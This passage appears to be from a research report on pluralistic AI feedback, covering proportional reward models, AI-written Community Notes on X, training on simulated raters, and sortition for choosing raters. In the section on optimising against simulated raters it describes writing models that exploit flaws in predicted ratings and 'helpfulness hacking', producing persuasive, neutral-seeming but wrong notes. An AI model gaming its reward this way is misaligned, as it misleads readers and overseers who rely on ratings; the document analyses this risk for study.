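Unlike Community Notes, the method does not require data on who made which judgment, only an estimate of how annotators divide on each pair. It therefore has the ambiguity already described. A set of two reward models, one ranking A, B, C and the other C, B, A, is perfectly calibrated to both of the populations in the earlier example. In the second population, half the people rank B first, but neither model does. A calibrated set reproduces the amount of disagreement on each pair, but its models need not correspond to any actual group.

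In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what a fixed number of equally weighted rankings can guarantee exactly. They assume every annotator has ranked the full list of responses. With 100 annotators and five output rankings, every 20 annotators who agree on something are entitled to one output ranking. They compare three definitions of agreement, which the table illustrates for 40 annotators and the top three places.

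| Definition | If 40 of the 100 annotators | At least two of the five outputs must | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional proportionality | put a response in their top three | put it in their top three | Yes |
| Proportionality for solid coalitions | have the same three responses on top, in any order | have those three on top | Yes |
| Pairwise proportionality | prefer one response to another | prefer it too | No |

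The choice of definition matters because rankings that satisfy positional proportionality can still contradict a majority of annotators. Suppose four annotators rank responses A, B and C. Two rank them A, B, C, one ranks them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. The output rankings A, C, B and C, B, A satisfy positional proportionality, but both place C above B, even though three of the four annotators prefer B to C.

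Pairwise proportionality is the criterion closest to the data that annotators provide, but it is the one that can be impossible to satisfy. For any number of outputs from two up, if there are at least two more annotators than outputs, there is some set of rankings for which no outputs can satisfy it. With two outputs, both must order a pair the same way if annotators are unanimous on it, and they must order it in opposite ways if annotators split evenly. Enough of these requirements can contradict one another.

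This is consistent with the result on calibrated sets, which allows an average error across all pairs. A developer can get close on most pairs but cannot promise every group its fair share on every pair. The developer can make that promise when opinions have a simple structure, such as single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when the responses lie on a line (from least to most cautious, for example) and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their favourite point in either direction.

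The positive results also depend on being able to construct rankings that no annotator holds. Halpern, Liu and colleagues give an example with four annotators and two outputs in which no choice of two annotators' own rankings satisfies any of the three definitions. Picking a few annotators to represent the rest may therefore not be proportional, even when everyone's views are known.

### When a user sees only one answer

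All of these guarantees depend on having more than one place to fill. With 100 people and one place, justified representation protects people only if all 100 approve the same statement, so a statement that 99 approve has no claim to the place. The three definitions for rankings become equally weak, because any one annotator's ranking satisfies them all. A chatbot that gives each user one answer has only one place to fill for every prompt.

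Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues describe several ways a developer can use a proportional set of models. The system can show answers from all the models side by side, which preserves the proportions but gives the user more to read. It can merge the answers into one consensus text, which raises the same questions about compromise as bridging. It can also let each user choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

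The models could also vote on a single answer, but giving each group a proportional share of the jury does not make the results proportional. If one model in five represents a minority and the jury decides by majority, the minority can lose on every prompt where the other four models agree.

Random choice has a cost that is easy to calculate. Suppose 80% of users want one kind of answer and 20% want another.

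| Method | Majority users who get what they want | Minority users who get what they want | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Choose at random in proportion | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Let each user choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Proportional random choice helps some minority users, but fewer people overall get the answer they want, because the system often gives minority answers to majority users and vice versa. It suits creative work and also users who make many requests, since they see a mixture of answers over time.

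Letting users choose looks best in the table, but users then don't have to share anything, and the size of a group no longer matters. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers, one of their reasons for keeping the set of models small. Individual choice also cannot settle questions where the answer affects other people. For example, a developer needs one policy for everybody on whether a model should help someone write a misleading political advertisement.

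Proportionality suits a slate of principles, a set of reward models and a varied stream of creative output, because each has several places to fill. It is of little use when the model must give one answer to a factual question or follow one rule about harm to third parties.

### Whether harmful views get a share

Proportional rules give a group influence according to its size, whatever the group wants. If 20 of 100 participants agree on a statement that a chatbot should insult members of a religious minority, they can claim one of five places for it. A developer might reasonably refuse to use a proportional rule for this reason.

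Smaller groups have no claim to a place, which offers some protection, but how much depends on the number of places. With 50 places, two people would be enough to claim one. Majority rule is also unreliable, because it excludes harmful views only when most people reject them. If 60 of the 100 wanted the insults, a majority vote would adopt the policy outright, while a proportional rule would give them three of every five places. The problem is letting either kind of vote decide everything.

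The usual reply is to set limits first and share influence within them. Cities do this when officials remove unlawful projects before residents vote. The proof for generated statements still holds under such limits, because it applies to any set of possible statements. If the organisers exclude some statements, the guarantee covers groups of 20 who agree on a permitted one. The organisers would also have to check what the language model writes, since it may produce an insult despite a rule against them.

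Limits are harder to apply to reward models, which score every response and have no list of options from which harmful ones could be removed. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues propose removing outliers, which are reward models that disagree with a random annotator much more often than the best possible model does. They prove that outliers cannot have much weight in a well-calibrated set. If the best possible model disagrees with annotators 10% of the time and the set is perfectly calibrated, models that disagree more than half the time have at most a quarter of the weight. Removing them leaves a typical calibration error of at most 25 percentage points. But if the typical error is already 10 points before removal, the corresponding threshold for an outlier rises to 110% disagreement, which no model can reach, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

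Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm. It averages over all prompts, so a reward model that favours abuse of one religious group would still have a low disagreement score if it shared most people's taste in recipes and computer code. A model that defends an unpopular group against widespread prejudice could have a higher score. A developer would do better to define the prohibited behaviour directly and train every model in the set to avoid it. This fits the distinction Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues draw between safety, where annotators may share a common standard, and matters on which people's answers differ with their backgrounds and beliefs.

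The people who set limits on permissible statements have power that the proportional rule does not distribute. Most participants would probably accept the developer's decision on insults to a religious minority, but on abortion, many people on each side regard the other side's position as seriously harmful. In the later pilot, the five people who wanted abortion to be a crime in all cases were too few to claim a place, so the organisers did not have to decide whether their statement was permissible. If there had been 20 of them, excluding the statement in advance would have settled part of the question put to participants.

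## Field trials and experiments that apply bridging to AI output

X already uses bridging to decide which AI-written notes to show the public, whereas pilots of proportional representation for AI have involved a few hundred people at a time. X has let AI systems propose Community Notes since September 2025. These notes are labeled as AI-written, and people still do all the rating.

On X, each piece of AI output must pass a bridging test before the public sees it. A developer could also use a bridging score as a reward during training, so that the model learns to write text that opposing groups would both accept, or use bridging to select the principles that a model learns to follow. Of these three uses, screening output before publication has by far the most evidence.

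### A three-month trial on X

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post users had flagged, one language model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings.

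Li and Bakker estimated how the AI notes' advantage depended on the rater's position f on the viewpoint line that Community Notes infers from past ratings. Negative positions correspond to left-leaning rating records and positive ones to right-leaning records. On the 0-to-1 scale that Community Notes uses for ratings, their main estimate is:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × f − 0.190 × f²

| Rater's position | Estimated advantage of AI notes |
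|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| +0.5 | 0.01 |
| +1 | −0.17 |

Raters in the centre scored AI notes about ten percentage points higher than human ones. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, but much faster on the right, where it turns negative beyond about +0.55. The values at the ends depend partly on the curve that Li and Bakker chose to fit, but a simpler analysis gives similar results. When they sorted raters into left, neutral and right, the estimated advantage was about 0.10 for the left and neutral groups and 0.01 for the right, which is not clearly different from zero. Li and Bakker describe the result as more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is true of the three groups' averages. However, a bridging rule depends on the less enthusiastic side, and the gain on the right was slight.

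Despite the better ratings, X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.07%) than of the human notes (18.02%). Timing probably explains much of this gap. X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, while people could write notes at any time. On the 814 posts that received both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. The later notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the earlier ones, and the scoring formula keeps the scores of notes with few ratings closer to zero.

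To remove the difference in exposure, Li and Bakker recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. But this left only about eight ratings per note, and the difference in the share of notes that would have reached the display threshold (2.40% against 1.89%) was not significant. The method also does not control for the order in which people read the notes, so a rater may have judged one note after learning the facts from another.

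The AI notes had only a small advantage in direct comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal in 71.0% of cases. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. An AI developer who collected only forced choices between two answers would record a preference of about 54 to 46 and miss that most of the paired ratings were equal.

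Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% against 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%). They also called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), commonly because the system had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect at about the same rate. So raters seem to have approved of the AI notes because of their sourcing and tone, and the trial provides no evidence that the notes were more accurate. Li and Bakker found that the websites cited in AI notes had somewhat better reputations, but a reputable source may still not support the sentence that cites it.

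### How AI came to write half of the displayed notes

In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to an analysis reported by Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator put the share for the first three weeks of May 2026 at 50.3%, again from eight AI contributors. It said the power to correct posts was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

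X itself has since become the largest of these writers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), all members of the Community Notes team, describe its system, the Community Writer, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. The team runs it through several accounts, and in June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. They say that it uses the same public interface as outside writers and that the same algorithm scores its notes. The team that maintains the scoring algorithm therefore also produces about half of the displayed notes. Because the ratings and the scoring code are public, outsiders can check whether X's notes get special treatment in the scoring.

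Studies of all AI writers together find a much higher success rate than Li and Bakker found for theirs. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the US think tank R Street Institute, examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The two findings are compatible because Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, while R Street compared all notes on all posts. AI writers work from a list of posts that users have already questioned, while people may write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters see. Some of the difference in R Street's figures therefore reflects the choice of posts rather than the quality of the writing.

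R Street tried to isolate quality by counting only notes that had received a final verdict. By that measure, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, against 68.5% of human notes. It concludes that steering raters towards successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections that reach users. This assumes that undecided notes would do about as well as decided ones, which may not be true. The rates imply that only about one AI note in five got a verdict. Miller and colleagues found that 46% of undecided notes in June 2026 already had at least ten ratings, effectively the minimum for display, so a shortage of raters isn't the only obstacle. They also point out that contributors can decline to rate notes they don't find helpful, so some notes may be undecided because people saw them and chose not to rate them.

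### How the gate changes what AI writers attempt

An AI writer whose notes are tested thousands of times can learn to predict which ones will pass. X encourages this by allowing writers with higher hit rates to submit more notes a day. A writer's hit rate is the number of its notes judged helpful, minus the number judged unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes that have a status or enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore raises the expected net gain from about five helpful notes a day to about 100.

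The Community Writer predicts approval at almost every stage. One model estimates whether a post is likely to receive a successful note from anyone. Other models draft notes, and a further set filters out drafts that seem unlikely to be rated helpful. The largest list of posts contained 682,889 over four weeks. The first model passed 116,649 of them, the drafting models produced drafts for 76,787, and the system submitted notes on 8,981. X displayed a Community Writer note on 946.

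After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute, sorted by the raters' viewpoints, and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time. The Community Writer received 22% of all ratings and produced 52% of displayed notes. Of the ratings it received, 29% went to notes that X eventually displayed, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. However, a few early raters can cause a note to be deleted, and some deleted notes might have recovered as more people saw them.

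Prediction also makes bridging take effect earlier, when writers choose which notes to write. The gate rejects notes on which opposing groups disagree, so a writer with a limited quota has a reason not to write them. By X's published formula, a specialist in divisive subjects with a hit rate of 6% could publish 22 notes a day, while a writer on easier subjects with a hit rate of 20% could publish 500. This would add to the shortage of notes on polarising posts that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, and ratings data would not reveal it because unwritten notes receive no ratings.

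Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes, from AI and human writers combined, rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes. The team takes this to mean that people saw the AI note and felt no need for another, though in some cases perhaps no human writer would have noticed the post. Contested subjects remain a weak point. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined posts containing false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no displayed note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. NewsGuard chose the posts, so its figure is not a rate for election posts in general.

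### Letting raters revise the AI's draft

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which a language model drafts a note and then revises it in response to ratings and written suggestions. This process resembles human feedback for AI more closely than a simple vote on finished text does. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, describing it as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback".

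*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 note versions that the system produced up to 5 May 2026, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Final versions scored higher on the bridging measure than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved most. The model adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Revisions that drew on suggestions from raters at the political extremes tended to improve the score less.

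Yet X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones over the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters, too few for most notes to be displayed. Each version starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Part of the rise in scores could therefore come from different people rating the later versions, which weakens the evidence that the notes improved. Collaborative notes may also have been written for harder posts, since 76.5% of their posts had no other proposed note.

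Each revision is a new item that needs ratings from several sides, so an AI developer who revises often can run out of raters before learning whether any version has broad approval. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward and using the people who rated two versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have shifted.

### Using the bridging score as a reward

A gate can only reject output after the model has written it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training the writer on the same signal, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their group includes members of X's Community Notes team. The proposal works as follows:

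1. Train a model on past ratings to predict how different types of contributor would rate a note.
2. Have the writer draft a note, and predict a set of ratings for it from contributors with varied viewpoints.
3. Calculate the note intercept (the helpfulness score) that these ratings would produce.
4. Use the expected intercept as the reward, and adjust the writer to produce notes that score higher.

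The predicted ratings stay separate until the third step, unlike the pooled judgments in ordinary RLHF. A developer could combine them using the Community Notes formula, the lowest approval in any group, or a plain average, and compare the results without collecting new data. The proposal is a version of the predicted jury that Conitzer and colleagues recommended, with bridging as the explicit rule for combining ratings.

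X has come close to this with CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model that has extra training on Community Notes data and is used in the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues explain that the training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they do not specify the reward, so it is unclear whether CN Grok learned from a bridging score calculated in this way or from a simpler record of success. Their results also cover the whole system, including its filters and deletions, and do not isolate the effect of the training.

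*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, "reinforcement learning from community feedback", for a different method. It trains a language model using citations of scientific papers as the feedback. A preference model learns which of two items the community received better, and the language model then learns to produce output that wins such comparisons. A citation count adds up approval regardless of its source, so a paper can do very well with the support of a single research community. The study shows that signals from ordinary community behaviour can train a model, but it does not test bridging.

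### Optimising against simulated raters

Training on predicted ratings requires far fewer people than asking raters about every draft. But it trains the writing model to score well on the predictions, so the model can learn to exploit any gap between them and people's real opinions.

Bridging is especially sensitive to errors about the side that is harder to persuade. In the earlier example with five raters on each side of the viewpoint line, suppose all five on one side find a note helpful. If the model predicts that four of the other five will agree, the expected intercept is 0.49, above the display threshold of 0.40. If only two actually agree, the intercept is 0.30, so an error about two people makes a failing note appear to pass. If one group has given few ratings, the predictions for it will tend to be worse, and the reward depends most on those predictions.

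Searching through many drafts makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose the real scores of a writer's drafts average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the predictions contain random errors with the same standard deviation. The system always picks the draft with the highest predicted score.

| Number of drafts | Predicted score of the chosen draft | Its real score, on average |
|---|---|---|
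| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The chosen draft improves as more drafts are compared, but the prediction overstates its quality by a growing margin, because a draft is more likely to come first if the error is in its favour. With 100 drafts, the typical winner is predicted to clear the threshold safely but would actually fall just short of it. Systematic errors can do more harm. If the prediction model overrates a confident tone, for example, training can push the writing model towards that tone until real approval falls while predicted approval keeps rising.

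It is uncertain how large the gap would be in practice, though tests by Fish and colleagues showed that language models often mispredict individual opinions. The Community Writer's filters pass only drafts predicted to have a fair chance of approval, yet on the four main lists of posts, X displayed a note for only 7.9% to 10.5% of the posts on which the system submitted one. Some of the other notes failed because they received too few ratings, so these figures don't cleanly measure prediction error, but they show that a note can pass the filters and still be far from certain of approval.

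On X, human raters still decide whether a note is shown. If a note writer exploits a flaw in the simulated raters, the human raters will usually not be fooled in the same way, and the note stays hidden. An AI assistant's answers go straight to the user without this check, so the same training method is riskier for an assistant than for a note writer, even with equally good predictions.

Human approval of notes gives less protection against text that misleads the raters. Li and colleagues describe "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to maximise approval may learn to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are wrong, and to assemble convincing evidence for them. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, also warned that malicious actors could train models to favour certain narratives or exploit the rating mechanism "all while appearing neutral",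 as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Requiring approval from opposing sides helps against slanted notes, since one side has a motive to look for the flaw, but it does little against an error that neither side has a reason to suspect.

Li and colleagues also expect a simple version of their method to settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest rewarding notes that try a new approach as well as notes with high predicted scores. That might preserve variety, but novelty doesn't indicate accuracy. To address accuracy more directly, they suggest having two AI systems debate a note before a person rates it, one arguing for it and the other searching for misused sources and contrary evidence. A developer could also collect new human ratings throughout training and stop when predicted and actual scores begin to diverge. RLHF's existing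 penalty for drifting from the starting model would slow this divergence but not prevent it.

### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

An experiment at Google DeepMind tested the use of simulated raters to select statements for real groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a public question. One language model drafts statements for the whole group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a statement. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it in response.

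More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the system's statements to ones written by a human mediator. Group members' opinions also tended to move closer together during the exercise.

Predictions of individual preferences can help choose text that real people like, at least when the system uses them to select from a batch of drafts and the people then respond. Training a model over many steps against the same predictions would be a much harder test of their accuracy. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional facilitators, so outperforming them is easier than it sounds. The voting rule treated members as individuals and did not require approval from groups that usually disagree, so the result is evidence for simulated raters more than for bridging. The groups endorsed a paragraph about policy,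 and nobody trained an AI system to act on it.

### Filtering the principles

Anthropic took that further step in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the work. About a thousand US adults used Polis to propose and vote on rules for an AI's behaviour, contributing more than 1,100 statements and casting about 38,000 votes. Polis identified two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. The team removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, ranked the rest by group-informed consensus, and kept those with high scores. They then merged similar ideas and reworded them as instructions for comparing two responses.

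About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The team trained one model on each document. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it was more inclined to reframe the question positively where the other model refused.

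This is the fullest demonstration that a developer can use the output of a civic tool to train a model. It provides less evidence about bridging as a selection rule, because the team did not train a third model on the statements with the most total votes. The two groups mostly agreed, so the two rules might have chosen nearly the same statements. The lower bias could come from the wording of a few principles, and a constitution written by Anthropic's staff with the same emphasis might have had the same effect.

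The score also left some conflicts unresolved. One proposed statement put the common good above individual liberty, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. The constitution therefore has no principle for cases where the two values conflict, so the model's answers in those cases depend on the developer's earlier training and on how the remaining principles apply.

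The project had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. Anthropic's staff chose which of the public's principles to adopt and did not have to follow the Polis scores.

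## Sampling data on who gives the feedback

A bridging score or a proportional rule can combine only the judgments of the people who took part. For example, the adults who helped write Anthropic's public constitution all lived in the United States, so no way of counting their votes could have included the views of people elsewhere. Citizens' assemblies have well-developed methods for choosing participants, and researchers have tested them on data from real selections.

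### How an assembly fills its seats

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually begin by inviting thousands of people at random. Typically 2–5% accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Those who accept form a pool of volunteers and report characteristics such as age, sex and education. The organisers set quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of panel members with each characteristic. For instance, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women. A selection algorithm then draws a panel from the pool by lottery, subject to the quotas.

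Even inviting people fairly can be difficult. In Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, so organisers can draw people from only a limited number of places. *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, presents algorithms that choose the municipalities while still giving every resident the same chance of selection.

Quotas are necessary because some groups volunteer much more often than others. Suppose a population is half graduates and half non-graduates, and the organisers invite 1,000 of each to fill a ten-seat panel. Eighty graduates and 20 non-graduates accept. A panel that resembles the population needs five of each, so each graduate who accepted has a 6.25% chance of a seat (5 in 80) and each non-graduate has a 25% chance (5 in 20). Giving every volunteer the same 10% chance would on average produce a panel of eight graduates and two non-graduates.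 When volunteering is this uneven, no algorithm can provide both a representative panel and equal chances for volunteers.

The unequal chances are easier to defend when you consider everyone invited. Five of the 1,000 invited graduates and five of the 1,000 invited non-graduates get a seat, so the quotas restore equality between the two groups. But they cannot restore it between individuals, because the 20 non-graduates who volunteered may differ from the 980 who did not.

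### Leximin

When organisers set quotas on several characteristics, many lotteries can satisfy them, and some give people much less equal chances of selection than others. Suppose the panel in the example must also have five younger and five older members. Both lotteries in this table always meet the quotas.

| Group | Volunteers | Chance in a careless lottery | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
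| Younger graduates | 60 | 1.7% | 6.25% |
| Older graduates | 20 | 20% | 6.25% |
| Younger non-graduates | 10 | 40% | 12.5% |
| Older non-graduates | 10 | 10% | 37.5% |

The careless lottery always seats one younger graduate, four older graduates, four younger non-graduates and one older non-graduate. Leximin, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues introduced, maximizes the lowest individual chance of selection, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it seats four younger graduates in 75% of draws and three in the rest, and the quotas then fix how many people come from each of the other groups. No lottery that meets the quotas can give everyone a chance above 6.25%.

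Real pools allow too many panels to list, so Leximin starts with a few valid panels, finds the fairest lottery over them, and searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer. It repeats this until no such panel exists. The lottery is then provably optimal.

Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with the Sortition Foundation's previous method, which picked members one at a time and tried at each step to avoid breaking a quota later. They used data from ten real panels, and the table shows five of them.

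| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, previous method | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Sortition Foundation | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
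| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The previous method almost never chose some volunteers, typically those with several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. In the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance of being chosen under the previous method than anyone had under leximin. Leximin also reduced inequality in these chances, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0% to 100%. The coefficient barely changed for MASS LBP's panel, but fell by a median of 12 percentage points across the other nine.

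A larger comparison found a smaller gain. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) collected data from 86 selections and could compare all the methods on 47 of them. On those 47, the average Gini coefficient was 50.5% for the older method, 44.1% for leximin, and 47.8% for a lottery that gives every valid panel the same probability. This lottery is less equal than leximin but easy to explain, because it is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas. Their software produces the same result much faster. The lottery also avoids a drawback of leximin, which draws from a small set of panels and so can tie one volunteer's selection closely to another's.

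### False answers and missing members

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie, because their chances of selection depend on characteristics they report themselves. Organisers can check some of these, such as age, but not opinions. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a ten-seat climate panel that reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change, when only four of the 100 volunteers belong to that group. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, or about 8%. If that volunteer claimed to be less concerned, they would compete with four others for two seats and have a 40% chance.

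Any method that fills the quotas gives volunteers some incentive to lie about their characteristics, but leximin can make that incentive extreme. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues prove that, however large the pool, a volunteer can sometimes go from no chance of selection to certain selection by lying. Leximin raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest, so a person who claims a rare combination of characteristics can become indispensable. Minimising the highest chance instead gives the best protection against lying, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

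Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

In the example with age, Goldilocks would give every non-graduate a 25% chance, whereas leximin gives the older ones 37.5%. The younger graduates' chance would fall from 6.25% under leximin to 4.2% under Goldilocks. On real data, Baharav and Flanigan found that Goldilocks kept the lowest chances nearly as high as leximin does, while keeping the highest chances nearly as low as possible.

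Dropouts can also unbalance a panel before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or insecure housing dropped out more often. Organisers keep alternates, but must choose them before they know who will drop out.

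Assos and colleagues estimate each member's probability of dropping out and choose the alternates that would best restore the quotas on average. In simulations where the estimates were correct, a set of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as choosing replacements from the whole pool afterwards. The results were mixed for actual dropouts in three US assemblies. In two of them, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did better, which suggests the estimates were poor. This method can also select the same people every time. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, instead choose a panel that can withstand errors in the estimates, while keeping every volunteer's chance of selection within limits the organiser sets.

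Dropouts are easier to handle in AI feedback, because annotators usually work separately and a developer can recruit replacements later. The developer still has to notice who is leaving, because if people with insecure work abandon long rating tasks more often, a pool that was balanced at recruitment will produce unbalanced data.

### Who rates AI responses

AI developers have mostly hired raters through companies such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, rather than choosing them by lottery, according to Conitzer and colleagues. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that helped establish training on human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Selecting for agreement is a sensible way to find careful workers, but it can also exclude people who understood the task and had different values.

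Halpern and colleagues set up the theorem connecting reward models to the Borda count by assuming that annotators are drawn at random from a target population. If the annotators are 40 contractors chosen another way, the reward model follows the Borda count of those contractors rather than that of the population.

Researchers have since built more varied datasets. The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. It links each person's ratings to a profile, which was a large advance on anonymous comparisons, and includes samples designed to represent the UK and US populations. But the average is only 20 people per country, and most countries had fewer because the UK and US samples were so large. Researchers can use PRISM to show that people differ, but not to learn much about what people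 in a particular small country want.

Meta went further in some respects with its Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The project surveyed representative samples of about 15,000 people in total across five countries, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons of AI responses. At its release, the dataset was the largest open multilingual dataset of preferences. The paper also describes it as the first in which several annotators judged the same prompts and explained their choices in their own words. The shared prompts also make the data usable for bridging.

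The project's main finding is that recruiting varied people is not enough, because language models tend to give similar responses to the same prompt. People with different values often can't express those differences by choosing between the responses. Suppose one annotator prefers traditional advice about family life and another prefers individualistic advice. If both responses are individualistic, the annotators' choices may show only which one is better written. The Meta team found that standard data collection failed to capture even major divisions in values. Deliberately generating contrasting responses improved what standard training methods could learn. An assembly has less of this problem because its members can propose options they were not given.

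### How much the choice of raters changes the model

A modest difference between groups can have a large effect after training. Suppose 60% of graduates prefer answer A to answer B, but only 30% of non-graduates do. In a pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, A wins 54% of comparisons. In a balanced pool, it wins 45%. Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time and the drift setting β is 5, as in the earlier examples. The model trained on the skewed pool then gives answer A 69% of the time and the one trained on the balanced pool gives it 27% of the time, so a nine-point difference in the data produces a 42-point difference in what users see.

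A 2025 study by Ali and colleagues confirmed that groups rate AI responses differently. The study collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the same kind of responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservative participants gave 27.9% higher scores for emotional awareness than liberal participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings also behaved differently. The method of combining ratings had a large effect too. Keeping the disagreement between raters reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. A developer who recruits a balanced group and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose much of the benefit of that balance.

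An earlier experiment, *Jury Learning* (2022), measured the effect on decisions. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual annotators would judge online comments, then let practitioners choose the make-up of the jury. The juries they chose were more diverse than the original annotators and changed 14% of the classifications. That figure relies on predicted votes, and it does not carry over to a chatbot's answers because the system only sorted comments into two classes. Still, a 14% change is large enough to matter for a system that moderates millions of comments, though it also suggests that most decisions did not depend on who sat on the jury.

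### Quotas without an agreed population

A city assembly takes its quotas from a census of the people the city governs, but a widely used AI model has no such population. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, including people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose application an employer sorts with AI. They add that some of those affected, such as small children and animals, would need other people to represent them.

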